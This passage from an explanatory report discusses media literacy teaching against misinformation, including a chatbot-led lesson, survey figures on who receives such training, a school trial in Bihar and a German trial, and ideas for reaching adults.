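Here a chatbot did the teaching, and it did not cover how AI persuades. It mostly gave people facts about particular rumours. A chatbot that changes people's minds about elections is also persuading them. The researchers restricted theirs to factual material, but someone else could give a similar chatbot a misleading script. Pupils who have learned to be wary of chatbots may also resist an honest one, as people did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment after a partisan warning.

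### Who gets taught

Most people have never had any of this teaching. A 2021 survey of 11 countries found that only 9% of Europeans aged 16 to 70 had received training in using online tools, according to *The Potential for Media Literacy* (2025). The survey excluded people over 70, who are among those that school courses cannot reach directly.

Schoenberger, reporting on the Bihar trial, describes teaching adults who have left school as an unsolved problem. Another problem is that a government may not want to teach children to recognise misinformation if its own politicians spread it. Badrinathan plans a further study in Brazilian public schools, which will compare two ways of teaching media literacy to find out what makes the teaching work.

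School courses also miss young people who leave early. In Bihar, 42% of pupils drop out before the tenth grade. The trial recruited only families who had a child in grades 8 to 12 and were interested in an extra course. Within that group, Amar and colleagues found no consistent differences in benefit by wealth, caste, religion or internet access at home. Moonshot's cartoon on scapegoating helped viewers with more education much more than those with less. Face-to-face teaching may narrow that gap, but the two programmes differed in nearly every other way.

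Political views may also affect who benefits. In the German trial, supporters of populist radical-right parties were the worst at telling true from false before the lessons. They would have the most to gain from a course, but some may see it as an attack on their politics and stay away.

The result for parents in Bihar suggests one way to reach adults who would never sign up for a course. A teacher could ask pupils to take home a chatbot's answer to a question that matters to the family, such as whether to buy a certain medicine, and check its main claim with a parent or grandparent. The trial did not test homework separately from the rest of the course, so this approach would need its own trial.
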